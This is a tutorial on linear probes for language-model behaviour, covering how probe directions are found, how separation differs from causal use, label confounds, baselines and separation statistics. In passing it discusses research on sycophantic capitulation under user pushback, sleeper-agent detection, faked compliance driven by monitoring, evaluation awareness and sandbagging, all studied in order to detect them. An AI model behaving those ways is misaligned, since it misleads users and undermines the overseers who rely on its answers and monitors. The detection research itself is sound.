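# Linear probes and behaviour classes: measuring separation and testing whether the model uses the direction

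## What a probe measures and what it leaves unanswered

A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes as input a neural network's activations, the numbers the network computes on its way to an output. Researchers use probes to test whether they can recover a property, such as the truth of a statement or the tone of a review, from a language model's activations. In recent work the property is often something the model is about to do, such as refuse a request or agree with a user who is wrong. The probe scores each example, and the study reports how well the scores separate the two kinds of behaviour.

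When a model answers a trivia question correctly and the user replies, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the model sometimes stands by its answer and sometimes apologises and gives a wrong one. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026), two small models switched to a wrong answer after objections like this in 41.8% and 43.1% of the cases where they had first answered correctly. Researchers use the term sycophancy for siding with the user at the expense of accuracy. A behaviour class is a group of examples in which the model does the same thing, whatever the prompts contain. Here, the conversations in which the model keeps its answer form one class, and those in which it gives the answer up form another. A probing study tests whether anything inside the model already differs between the two classes before it starts to reply.

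### Hidden states

Most current language models are transformers, networks that process text in a stack of layers. The model splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, one of the two models in the pushback study, each vector has 1,536 numbers and passes through 28 layers.

A layer's attention component moves information between positions in the text, so the vector at the last token can take in what came earlier. A small feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position separately. Each component computes an update and adds it to the vector instead of overwriting it, so the vector after any layer equals the original token vector plus every update so far (see the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). This running total is usually called the residual stream,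 and its value for one token after a given layer is a hidden state.

A 100-token prompt in a 28-layer model yields 2,800 hidden states, and the researcher has to choose which to read. In the pushback example, the natural choice is the last token of the prompt. By then the model has processed the question, its own answer and the user's objection, and it starts generating its reply from there. Aamir and Bin Adil read that position at every layer.

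### From hidden state to score

A linear probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by its own weight and adds up the products. The sum, known as the dot product, is the probe's score. For example, a high score might predict that the model will abandon its answer, and a low score that it will keep it. Researchers tend to prefer this simple form because a more powerful classifier might compute the property from other information in the hidden state, and its success would then reflect the classifier as much as the model.

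The probe's weights form a vector, and scaling that vector to length one gives a direction in the space of hidden states. The score measures how far a hidden state lies along that direction. Adding a multiple of the same direction to the hidden state while the model runs is called steering.

The simplest way to find a direction is to average the hidden states from conversations where the model gave up, average those from conversations where it held, and subtract one average from the other. This mean difference ignores how widely the hidden states scatter within each class, so it can separate the classes poorly. Suppose hidden states had only two coordinates, A and B, which vary independently. The classes differ on average by 2 in A and by 1 in B. Within each class, A has a standard deviation of 10, perhaps because it mostly reflects the topic of the question, while B has a standard deviation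 of 0.5. The mean difference points mostly along A, where the gap is larger, and the classes' average scores are only a quarter of a standard deviation apart.

The Fisher discriminant corrects for this. It weights each coordinate by the gap relative to the scatter, and also accounts for coordinates that vary together. In the example, nearly all the weight goes to B, and the classes end up about two standard deviations apart.

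Logistic regression also finds a direction, by adjusting its weights until the predicted probability of giving up fits the labels as closely as possible. If the two classes form bell-shaped clouds with the same scatter, logistic regression and the Fisher discriminant have the same ideal direction, as Sadeghi and Becker (2026) point out in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*. But a hidden state has thousands of coordinates, and a study may have only a few hundred examples. That is too few to estimate the scatter in full, so the Fisher calculation needs a correction before it works at all. With so few examples, logistic regression can drift towards whichever direction leaves the widest gap between the nearest members of the two classes. The two methods can therefore give different directions on the same data.

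The choice also depends on what the direction is for. Sadeghi and Becker compared reading and steering for two concepts, truthfulness and sentiment, in three models. In all six combinations, the best direction for reading the concept differed from the best one for steering it, and steering worked better with directions closer to the mean difference. The toy example suggests why. The Fisher discriminant gives A almost no weight because A is too noisy to read, but the classes still differ in A, and steering along the Fisher direction barely changes that part of the difference.

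### Where the caution came from

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the method back to studies from 2015 that predicted grammatical and semantic properties from word vectors. The use of linear probes to diagnose whole networks dates from the following year, when Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, attached a separate linear classifier to each of many layers in image-recognition networks and trained each one to identify the object in the picture. In ResNet-50, the probes' error fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block. They compared their probes to thermometers, which take readings at many points without disturbing anything. The method is well suited to their question, which was whether information about some factor was present at a given layer. It can't show whether later layers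 use that information, because it doesn't measure the network's own output.

By 2021, the main complaint about probes was that they don't show whether a model uses the information they find. Belinkov observed in a review that early work had largely assumed it does. One experiment he described contradicts that assumption. Ravichander and colleagues trained models on data in which every example had the same value of some linguistic property, so the property could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the models' hidden states.

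Researchers have intervened on hidden states to test whether a model uses what a probe finds, with mixed results. Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe to adjust a language model's hidden states and improved its subject-verb agreement, which suggests that the model used what the probe had found. Elazar and colleagues removed properties that probes could read easily, and the model's performance did not necessarily drop much. So you can't tell from a probe's accuracy alone whether the model uses the feature it found.

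### Four claims about a direction

Someone who announces "a direction for giving up under pushback" could mean any of four things.

| Claim | Meaning in the pushback example | Evidence needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separation | Scores differ between conversations where the model holds and those where it gives up | Scores on labelled conversations that played no part in choosing the direction |
| Steering | A push along the direction changes how often the model gives up | Runs with and without the push, and with equal pushes along unrelated directions |
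| Removal | Taking out the hidden state's component along the direction changes how often the model gives up | Runs with and without the component, and with unrelated directions removed |
| Causal use | Differences along the direction that arise in ordinary conversations help to produce the outcome | Runs in which only this component takes its value from another ordinary conversation |

Papers often shift from one of these to another. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) reviewed 186 claims in 50 papers and judged that roughly half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supports. They attribute this more to unsettled vocabulary than to unreliable findings. For example, some readers take "encodes" to mean that a probe can recover the property, while others take it to mean that the model computes with it.

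Separation is a correlation. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) treats it as a fact about what a reader can extract from the hidden state, and treats control over behaviour as a separate question. The hidden state may contain information from earlier processing that no later layer uses. In *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), a study of conflicting instructions, steering along the direction with the strongest separation worked poorly and caused refusals and repetition. Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) found something similar for pushback in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, where steering with probes on the residual stream worked less well than steering with probes on the attention components.

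Removing a direction stays closer to how the model normally works than adding one does, because it takes away something that was already there. It can also distinguish between directions that a separation test would treat alike. In larger models, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, found two directions that both passed their test for separation. Removing one cut the rate of giving up by 4.8 percentage points, while removing the other had no detectable effect. A null result doesn't prove that the model ignores the direction, since, as Barez and colleagues note, a redundant copy of the information or another pathway may keep the behaviour going. A positive result can also mislead, because removal can leave the hidden state with a value that never occurs in normal running, and the behaviour may change in reaction to that.

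A direction can separate the classes and work for steering even if the model does not normally use it to determine whether to concede. Suppose a direction controls how apologetic the reply will sound. A large push along it makes the reply so apologetic that the model concedes the point. Ordinary objections also move the hidden state along this direction, and slightly further in conversations where the model concedes, so the classes separate. But this movement is too small to change any answer, and something else in the hidden state determines whether the model concedes.

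In *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026) studied sycophancy in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by comparing runs under an instruction to be sycophantic with runs under the opposite instruction. Steering along their sycophancy direction lowered the average sycophancy score, as graded by another model, from 80.2 to 38.7. They then left the model unsteered and replaced only the component along the direction with its value from the matching run under the opposite instruction. This removed 29.73% of the shift towards sycophantic answers that the instruction had produced, while replacing the whole hidden state at the same layer removed 80.80%. The direction therefore played some part in the model's unsteered sycophancy but left most of it unexplained.

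The two measurements are on different scales, because the steering result comes from freely written replies and the replacement result from the model's preference between stored answers. Sycophancy on instruction may also work differently from sycophancy under pushback. I still take the gap seriously, because the same study found a much closer match for refusal. When Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu disabled the connections that build up the refusal direction, restoring the component along that single direction recovered 94.2% of the lost refusal signal.

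A probe used as a detector may only need to separate the behaviour classes. Barez and colleagues describe a probe that MacDiarmid and colleagues built to detect "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger in the prompt sets off a hidden harmful policy. The question-and-answer pairs used to build it could be unrelated to the harmful behaviour, yet a randomly chosen triggered prompt outscored a randomly chosen normal one more than 99% of the time. Such a probe can serve as an alarm even if no one knows whether the model uses the direction. It must still separate the classes in the conversations where it will run. A probe that detects something correlated with the behaviour, rather than the behaviour itself, can fail when one occurs without the other.

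To justify a steering method, researchers need evidence that it changes the model's behaviour as intended and leaves its other abilities reasonably intact. They don't have to show that the model itself uses the steering direction. Joshi and colleagues call a successful steering direction a "control handle", which is useful whether or not the model has a matching variable of its own. Explaining the model's behaviour takes more evidence. To claim that a model gave up its answer because its hidden state moved along some direction, a researcher has to show that the movement an ordinary objection produces is large enough to change the reply.

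## Choosing examples and labels so that the classes differ only in behaviour

A probe can use any difference between two classes, even one unrelated to the behaviour. Suppose a model mostly abandons its answers to chemistry questions and mostly keeps its answers to geography questions. A probe trained on those conversations can score well just by detecting chemistry. The topic is then a confound, a feature that differs between the classes and could produce the separation without the behaviour.

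When the probe reads the end of the prompt, researchers can't remove every difference between the classes other than behaviour. The hidden state there depends only on the prompt, so running the same conversation twice gives the same vector, even if random sampling leads the model to give up in one run and hold in the other. Two conversations with different hidden states must therefore differ somewhere in their text. Researchers can instead choose conversations whose other differences, such as topic, length, format or difficulty, don't correlate with the label.

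### Labelling by action or by prompt

Many studies label examples by what the prompt contains because that is easy. To study refusal, a researcher might collect harmful and harmless requests and treat the harmful ones as the refusal class. But models accept some harmful requests and refuse some harmless ones, so a probe trained on these labels may detect harmful requests rather than refusal.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished harmfulness from refusal in three chat models by using cases where the two don't match, such as harmful requests that the model accepted. They averaged the hidden states of refused harmful requests and of accepted harmless requests, then checked which average the mismatched cases were closer to. At the last token of the user's request, accepted harmful requests were closer to the refused harmful ones.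 At the last token of the whole prompt, a few formatting tokens later, they were mostly closer to the accepted harmless ones. The hidden states therefore grouped mainly by harmfulness at the first position and mainly by refusal at the second, a difference that labels based on the prompt alone would not have shown.

The two directions also had different effects. Zhao and colleagues took harmless requests and asked the model whether each one could cause harm. Steering along the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer from no to yes, while steering along the refusal direction tended to leave it at no.

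In a pushback study, the equivalent mistake is to compare conversations that contain an objection with conversations that don't, because the probe will detect the objection. Labelling by action requires running the model on every conversation and grading its replies, and one class may be very small. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026), objections with no supporting argument succeeded only 0.8% of the time on Gemma-2-9B. That left 12 usable examples, and the paper reported no pushback results for that model. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, had the same problem with a model's attempts to repair its own code. The model fixed 14 of the 266 programs that failed their tests at the first repair, too few to estimate a direction in 2,560 dimensions.

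Labelling examples by the model's action doesn't remove confounds in the prompts, because the action depends on the prompt too. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, compared refusals with confabulations, which are confident wrong answers, on factual questions that a model can't answer. All 147 refusals by Qwen3-1.7B were on questions about events after its training data ended, and nearly all of those questions name a year. A probe could therefore have separated the classes fairly well by detecting recent years. Kazei repeated the comparison using only questions about events after the training data ended, with 147 refusals and 246 wrong answers. The probe still beat the best classifier that saw only the question text, by 9.6 percentage points.

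### Using the model's own words or written ones

In a pushback conversation, the assistant's earlier answer may have been written by the model or by somebody else. Text from other writers is easy to produce and can supply examples of behaviour that the model rarely shows. But if one class contains more of it than the other, the probe can detect who wrote the text rather than the behaviour, perhaps from how predictable the text is to the model.

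In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) built a dataset of 163,016 transcripts for training lie detectors. Some of the lies came from models that the researchers had pressured or instructed to lie. They added text that the model had not produced to those groups of transcripts, so that the text's origin would not give away the label. Most of the other transcripts extend an existing conversation with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a yes-or-no reply. The earlier answer and the reply can each be honest or deceptive, and the dataset includes all four combinations, so "yes" is a lie in some transcripts and the truth in others. The researchers also balanced the labels exactly and controlled for length and the number of messages.

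Written examples can also reveal the label through their subject matter. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) describes a probe for faked compliance, where a model goes along with a request because of what it thinks training or monitoring will do to it. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the training examples. If only the examples of faked compliance had mentioned monitoring, the probe could have learned to detect that topic. The negative examples therefore included 75 pairs in which the writer discusses the threat at length and resists anyway, and another 70 in which the writer complies for unrelated reasons. The researchers placed each text after the same prompt as in the real run, kept it within set length limits, and passed it through the model under study to collect hidden states.

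*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) uses a simpler method for pushback. It replays one of the model's own earlier answers, byte for byte, in every version of a conversation. Only the follow-up line changes, and in the control version it is empty. The versions therefore do not differ in the content or author of the earlier answer.

### Matching within the same question

If every question contributes conversations to both classes, topic and difficulty can't separate them. Varying the wording of the objection can make the model give up its answer to a question in some conversations and keep it in others, but the wording may then become a confound. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) found that naming a particular answer in the objection raised the share of replies that matched the user's claim by 14.1 to 49.5 percentage points. If most objections name an answer in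 the class where the model gives up its answer, and most don't in the class where it keeps it, a probe can score well by detecting whether the objection names an answer.

The question and the wording can't both stay fixed, because the prompts would then be identical and so would their hidden states. A reasonable compromise is to pair every question with every wording, then compare the classes within each wording and, separately, within each question.

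Some researchers write matched pairs directly. The probe in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) came from 16 pairs of prompts, each with the same underlying task and matched for style, length and topic. One prompt in each pair suggested a test, for example by mentioning a benchmark, and the other suggested ordinary use. This removes most confounds, but the telltale words remain, and a probe might detect only those. *The Illusion of Intent* reports that probes for malicious requests can depend heavily on vocabulary. Deleting the most predictive words lowered the probes' AUROC from 1.0 to below 0.10. AUROC is the probability that a random positive example outscores a random negative one, so a probe left with no information would score about 0.5. These probes still responded to some difference between the classes, but they now ranked most harmless requests above most malicious ones.

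A probe can depend just as heavily on format. To find out whether models recognise when they are being tested, researchers had trained probes to distinguish benchmark questions from ordinary chat messages, which also differ in format. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, first gave the benchmark questions and chat messages the same distribution of lengths, then added two groups whose format does not indicate their purpose. The table gives the share of each group that a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct classified as a test.

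| Prompts | Probe trained on benchmark questions and chat messages only | Probe trained on all four groups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Opening lines from a dialogue benchmark | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Chat messages | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Chat messages rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The probe trained in the usual way had learned to detect the benchmark format. It's less clear what the probe trained on all four groups learned. Both groups of chat messages came from one collection, ShareGPT, and all the informal test prompts came from the dialogue benchmark MuTual. Devbunova tested this probe on new prompts from the same four groups, so the probe could have succeeded by recognising where each prompt came from.

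### Reading a token before the behaviour appears

A probe that reads the model's reply can detect words the model has already written. If it reads the hidden state just after "I apologise for the mistake", near-perfect separation is no evidence of what led to the apology. Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, avoided this by taking labels from the model's finished output while the probe read only the prompt. On multiple-choice questions, a probe at the last prompt token predicted which answer Llama-3.1-8B would reach after writing an explanation, though its accuracy varied widely between datasets. On one dataset, probes that read tokens from the first quarter of the question did little better than chance, and accuracy jumped at the final tokens.

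A probe that reads the last prompt token can still pick up the wording of the reply, because the model is about to produce its first word. Kazei took the direction that separated refusals from confabulations in Qwen3-1.7B's last layer and computed which output tokens it promotes most strongly. The top ten were all versions of "as", and the model's refusals nearly always began "As of my knowledge cutoff". A late-layer probe for a decision may therefore detect the first word of the reply. In a pushback study, it might detect "I" or "You" if concessions tend to open with "I apologise" and defences with "You're right to check". Comparing layers and checking whether the classes still separate among replies with the same first word would help distinguish the decision from the wording.

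The length of the upcoming reply is another possible confound. According to *How Much is Left?* (2026), language models linearly encode how much output remains. If concessions are longer than defences, a probe can separate them by length before the model has written anything.

Some studies average hidden states over the whole reply, which makes the result depend on the reply's layout. A LessWrong post, *a deception probe result changed when i averaged different*, describes a probe trained on role-played lies and tested on sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming. The author replaced 912 varied test replies with one fixed sentence stating the chosen answer. This raised the AUROC from 0.221 to 0.428 when the probe used the average over the whole reply, but lowered it from 0.577 to 0.385 when a separately trained probe used only the last four tokens. The replacement also deleted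 the replies' reasoning, so format may not explain the whole change. Even so, the two ways of averaging lead to opposite conclusions about the effect of the fixed sentence.

### When the label is the dataset

In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested whether Qwen3-14B represents three types of reasoning differently: deduction (applying rules to reach a necessary conclusion), induction (generalising from examples) and abduction (looking for the best explanation). They took 250 tasks for each type from a different benchmark, using LogiQA 2.0 for deduction, ARC-Challenge for induction and αNLI for abduction. They labelled each task by its benchmark, not by how the model reasoned. At layer 32 of 40, a linear probe on the last prompt token identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy.

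A probe trained to name the benchmark necessarily also reached 100%, because the two sets of labels are the same. The benchmarks differ in obvious ways. For instance, LogiQA and ARC questions have four options, while αNLI questions have two. The study reports 33.3% accuracy for a classifier given only the number of options. That figure looks wrong, because such a classifier could identify every αNLI task and guess correctly on half of the rest, for an accuracy of 66.7%. When the researchers kept only the two benchmarks with four options, the hidden-state probe remained nearly perfect, so it could tell those two apart without using the option count.

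Sahoo and colleagues then tried to remove format from the hidden states. They used regression to predict each of the 5,120 coordinates from the source benchmark, the number of options and the length of the reply. They subtracted the predictions and trained a new probe on what was left. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, against 33.3% for guessing, and they concluded that format explained the entire separation.

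The conclusion doesn't follow, because the regression included the source. Suppose one coordinate averages 5 on the deductive tasks, 2 on the inductive tasks and −1 on the abductive tasks. A regression with source as an input predicts those three averages, and subtracting them leaves every class with an average of zero. The coordinate then no longer helps logistic regression separate the classes. The same happens in every coordinate, apart from a small remainder that ridge regression, the method used, can leave. Accuracy would have dropped to chance even if the original differences had come entirely from reasoning. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure may remove real signal, and they suggest regressing out only option count and reply length. These data still couldn't show whether the remaining differences came from reasoning, since the benchmarks also differ in vocabulary and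 subject.

They also compared the model's written reasoning with short descriptions of the three types. The closest description matched the intended type 42.5% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. They take this as evidence that the model reasons in much the same way across all three types. With several hundred replies, though, the gap is probably not due to chance, and it could reflect either some difference in reasoning or just the vocabulary of each benchmark.

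The steering test is similarly weak. The researchers took tasks that the model had answered wrongly and steered it from one reasoning type towards another, along the difference between the class averages. This corrected 40.0% of the answers, compared with an average of 31.7% for 20 random directions of the same strength. Five of the random directions did at least as well as the chosen one, which gives p = (5 + 1)/(20 + 1) = 0.286. The chosen direction would have had to beat all 20 to bring p below 0.05. The test used at most 15 tasks, so the gap amounts to about one task. Whether an answer becomes correct is also an indirect measure of whether the model has changed its type of reasoning. The result is therefore little evidence for or against the direction affecting reasoning.

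The study does establish that perfect accuracy on these three benchmarks is no evidence of separate reasoning types. Two designs could go further:

- **Several sources per class.** Deductive tasks might come from both LogiQA and FOLIO, with at least two benchmarks for each of the other types. The researcher trains the probe on some benchmarks and tests it on the rest. Recognising individual benchmarks no longer helps, though the deductive benchmarks may still share a format that the others lack.
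- **All classes from one source.** If one benchmark contains several types of reasoning in the same layout and on the same subjects, its format can't identify the type. Sahoo and colleagues propose this for subtypes within LogiQA.

Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) partly followed the single-source design in *Structured but Silent*, which studies what kind of outside help a request calls for, such as looking something up or making a booking. Half of their training data came from 100 scenarios, each with one request for each of eight classes, all written by the same model. The validation and test data came from 110 other scenarios of the same kind, and no scenario appeared in more than one of the three sets. They also wrote 220 requests with misleading wording, such as a question about a report titled "Current Stock" that already states the number it asks for. On these, probes in four models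 beat the best text-based classifier by about 20 to 24 percentage points. It would be hard to get that result by detecting topic or keywords.

### Controlling for the model's confidence

Some confounds are properties of the model's output. A model is probably more likely to abandon an answer it was unsure of, so a probe for abandoning answers may mostly detect uncertainty. A researcher can estimate uncertainty without a probe, from the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens.

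Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability in Transformers*, measured how much of a probe's correlation with a model's errors remains after controlling for other variables. The paper measured error by per-token loss, which is high when the model gives a low probability to the actual next token. In GPT-2 124M, the probe's score had a rank correlation of 0.549 with the loss. Controlling for the probability of the model's top choice and the length of the hidden-state vector reduced the correlation to 0.282, with nearly all of the drop coming from the first control. Adding a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over tokens reduced it further, to 0.196. Across 13 models, the first two controls removed an average of 57.7% of the original correlation.

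Whether to control for the model's confidence depends on the claim. If a monitor can already see output probabilities, the separation that remains after the control is what the probe adds. But if the aim is to explain why models concede, the control could remove part of the mechanism the researcher wants to find, because low confidence may be one of the causes. It makes sense to report the result both with and without the control, and to say which result the claim depends on.

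### Baselines and regression

The most useful check is to train a classifier on the text alone, with the same labels and the same training and test split. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) uses logistic regression on counts of words, word pairs or short character sequences, with extra weight for rare ones. A second baseline uses only the number of characters. *Represented but misread* (2026) adds 14 surface statistics, such as sentence length and punctuation, and a probe on the average token vector before the first layer. For pushback, a format-only baseline could use the wording of the objection and the number of messages.

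These baselines can make a probe's accuracy less impressive. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), a probe identified which of ten emotions a description expressed with 63.6% accuracy, where guessing would give 10%. A classifier trained on word counts reached 54.6%. Kazei reports the probe's margin over the strongest of four such baselines as the main result. In distinguishing refusals from confabulations, the margin was 7.4 percentage points in Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 in Gemma 2 2B. In Llama 3.2 3B it was 2.2 points, which is within the variation between test splits.

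The text classifier should be given exactly the text the model had processed when the probe was applied. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) does this by cutting the classifier's text at the character where the probe is applied. Matching the text is especially important after a model has reasoned in writing. *Why2Speak* (2026) found that probes beat a classifier on the input text modestly before the reasoning and by much more after it. If the classifier wasn't given the reasoning, some of that later advantage may come from words the model had already written.

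If a probe outperforms a text classifier, that shows only that the probe uses information this particular classifier can't extract. It doesn't prove that the information was absent from the text, because the hidden state is computed from the text, and a powerful enough classifier could in principle recover anything a probe finds.

Regression is useful for removing a covariate that varies within each class. Di Cicco used it to test whether a probe for code correctness was detecting prompt length. The probe used Qwen3-4B's hidden state from before the model wrote any code to predict whether the program would pass its tests, with an AUROC of 0.881. Prompt length alone gave 0.657. Di Cicco regressed each coordinate of the hidden state on prompt length, fitting only on the training data, and subtracted the predicted values from both the training and test data. The AUROC fell to 0.842, so length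 accounted for little of the probe's success. Unlike the source in the reasoning study, prompt length overlapped between the classes, so removing it did not automatically remove the label.

This rules out a simple effect of length, but the tasks also ranged from easy to hard, and the probe may have detected how difficult each one looked. Kazei studied a related task, predicting whether Qwen3-1.7B would answer a factual question correctly, and included expected difficulty in the strongest baseline. The hidden state then added only 2.4 percentage points, no more than the variation between test splits.

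Another check is to test the probe, without retraining, on examples from a new source. This check is weak if the new source has the same confound. For example, a probe for calculation that works on a second set of mathematics problems may still be detecting mathematics. When Kazei transferred probes for correct answers between three question sets, the probe for Llama 3.2 3B kept about 81% of its advantage over always guessing the more common label. The advantage collapsed for Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma 2 2B, which suggests that their probes had relied largely on features of the questions they were trained on.

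## Computing the separation and interpreting its size

The probe gives each labelled example a score, and separation is measured by comparing the scores of the two classes. Suppose that conversations where the model abandons its answer score 3 on average, and conversations where it keeps its answer score 1. The gap of 2 means little by itself, because doubling the probe's weights would double the gap without changing the model. The gap needs to be compared with the scatter of scores within each class.

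The usual statistics either divide the gap between the class means by the spread of the scores or use only the order of the scores. In the formulas below, the positive class is the one the probe should score higher. Its scores have mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁, and the negative class has μ₀ and σ₀.

- Fisher ratio = (μ₁ − μ₀)² / (σ₁² + σ₀²)
- Class separation ratio (CSR) = |μ₁ − μ₀| / √(σ₁² + σ₀²)
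- d-prime = |μ₁ − μ₀| / √((σ₁² + σ₀²) / 2)
- AUROC = the share of positive-negative pairs that the probe ranks correctly, with ties counting as half
- Balanced accuracy = the average of two shares, positives above a threshold and negatives below it

In the example, if both standard deviations were 1, the Fisher ratio would be 4/2 = 2, the CSR would be 1.41 and d-prime would be 2. The Fisher ratio is always the square of the CSR, and d-prime is the CSR times √2. Some papers divide by the average variance instead of the sum, which doubles the Fisher ratio, so a study should include the formula it used.

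### From the gap to the error rate

If the scores in each class follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, the CSR determines the AUROC. When we draw one example at random from each class, independently, and subtract the negative example's score from the positive example's, the difference is also normally distributed, with mean μ₁ − μ₀ and variance σ₁² + σ₀². The AUROC is the probability that this difference is above zero. Since the mean difference is CSR standard deviations above zero, AUROC = Φ(CSR), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. This holds even if the scores are more spread out in one class than in the other.

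Accuracy also depends on the threshold. If both classes have the same standard deviation, the best threshold for balanced accuracy is halfway between the means. Each mean is then half of d-prime, or CSR/√2, standard deviations from the threshold, so the best balanced accuracy is Φ(CSR/√2).

The last column of the table uses a stricter threshold, which only 1% of negatives exceed. That threshold lies 2.33 standard deviations above the negative mean, so the probe detects a share Φ(d-prime − 2.33) of the positives. The last three columns assume normally distributed scores, and the last two also assume equal standard deviations.

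| CSR | Fisher ratio | d-prime | AUROC | Best balanced accuracy | Detection at 1% false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.691 | 0.64 | 5% |
| 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0.841 | 0.76 | 18% |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 2.12 | 0.933 | 0.86 | 42% |
| 2 | 4 | 2.83 | 0.977 | 0.92 | 69% |
| 3 | 9 | 4.24 | 0.999 | 0.98 | 97% |

In the earlier example with coordinates A and B, the mean difference has an AUROC of 0.57 (a d-prime of about 0.25), and the Fisher discriminant has an AUROC of 0.92 (a d-prime of about 2). Sadeghi and Becker note that if the hidden states in both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance, no score has a higher AUROC than the Fisher discriminant.

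The formulas for CSR and d-prime use the absolute gap, so they don't show which class scored higher. When the vocabulary test described earlier lowered some probes' AUROC below 0.10, their CSR would still have been at least 1.28 under the normal model. On new data, it's safer to keep the sign of the gap.

### Equal AUROC, different detection

Two probes with the same CSR and AUROC can perform very differently at a strict threshold. Suppose the CSR is 2 and one class has three times the standard deviation of the other. The AUROC is 0.977 whichever class has the larger standard deviation. If the positives do, the probe detects 91% of them at a 1% false-alarm rate. If the negatives do, the threshold must be much higher to keep false alarms at 1%, and the probe detects only 26% of the positives.

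*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tested monitors that combine hidden states with features of the visible text. On a benchmark for recognising high-stakes inputs, the monitor reached an AUROC of 0.957 and detected 64.2% of positives at a threshold intended for 5% false alarms. On another, for predicting refusals, it had a lower AUROC of 0.935 but detected more positives, 71.9%. The equal-variance normal model would predict detection rates of 78% and 69%. Gao's deliberately cautious thresholds may explain part of the difference from these predictions, but someone comparing monitors by AUROC alone would still have expected the opposite ranking.

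The normal assumption can also fail in other ways. *Estimating class separability of text embeddings with persistent homology* (2023) makes the same point about Fisher's ratio, which summarises each class by its mean and standard deviation. A few extreme scores can inflate the standard deviation and lower the CSR even when the classes hardly overlap. A histogram of each class's scores will usually show this, and comparing the measured AUROC with Φ(CSR) is a quick check.

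### Rescaling and saturation

A logistic regression probe can output either the raw dot product (plus a constant) or a probability between 0 and 1. The sigmoid function converts the raw score into the probability. It preserves the order of the examples but squeezes together scores far from zero.

Applying a sigmoid to the scores doesn't change the AUROC, which depends only on their order. The best achievable accuracy and the detection rate at a given false-alarm rate also stay the same, provided that the threshold is transformed with the scores. The CSR, d-prime and the Fisher ratio stay the same only when every score is rescaled by the same factor or shifted by the same amount. Take three negative examples with raw scores of −6, −4 and −2, and three positive ones with 2, 4 and 6. The CSR is 3.5. After the sigmoid, the negatives score 0.002, 0.02 and 0.12, the positives score 0.88, 0.98 and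 0.998, and the CSR rises to 12.4, although the probe is no better at telling the classes apart. It therefore makes sense to compute the CSR on the raw scores, which are often closer to a normal distribution, and to report that raw scores were used.

AUROC and accuracy saturate because neither can exceed 1. With 100 examples in each class, there are 10,000 positive-negative pairs. Under the normal model, the probe is expected to misrank about 13 of them at a CSR of 3 and fewer than one at a CSR of 4. Above that, the measured AUROC will nearly always be 1.000, however far apart the classes are.

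The CSR can still rank layers or directions that all have a perfect AUROC, because it keeps rising as the classes move further apart. At that point it measures the distance between the bulk of each class and no longer corresponds to errors on the test set. A perfect AUROC is common when the training set is small, since a probe with thousands of weights can perfectly separate a few hundred examples even if their labels are random.

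### The "125×" probe

There is no standard scale for the CSR. One scale in use comes from *ARC-8B* (Napolitano, 2026), a self-published model card, which is the page that accompanies a model on the sharing site Hugging Face. It described a CSR of 1 as "barely separable", 2 as "good" and anything above 10 as "excellent", and reported a CSR of 125 for a repetition detector. The card is an example of how people use the statistic, but it isn't good evidence about language models.

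The bands don't fit the table well. At a CSR of 1, a random positive scores higher than a random negative 84% of the time, which would count as a clear result in many probing studies. At a CSR of 10, normal scores would produce about one misranked pair in 10²³. No dataset could distinguish a CSR of 10 from a CSR of 6, so the top band has no practical meaning under the normal model.

ARC (Adaptive Repetition Controller) reads the hidden states of an 8-billion-parameter model at all 32 layers, compresses each one from 4,096 numbers to 16, and takes a weighted average. A small neural network then turns the average into a risk between 0 and 1 that the text is about to repeat itself. Napolitano publishes the system from an account called LoganResearch. Another card from that account, *Adaptive Repetition Controller*, explains the number 125 differently, as the mean risk at tokens that will repeat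 (0.998) divided by the mean risk at tokens that won't (0.008).

A ratio of means ignores scatter altogether, and when the denominator is close to zero, tiny changes in it dominate the result. The card's own training record makes this easy to see. (F1 combines precision, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall, the share of positives that the detector catches. The differences are calculated from the two means.)

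| Training step | Mean risk, repeating | Mean risk, not repeating | Ratio | Difference | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3,000 | 0.946 | 0.076 | 12 | 0.870 | 0.96 |
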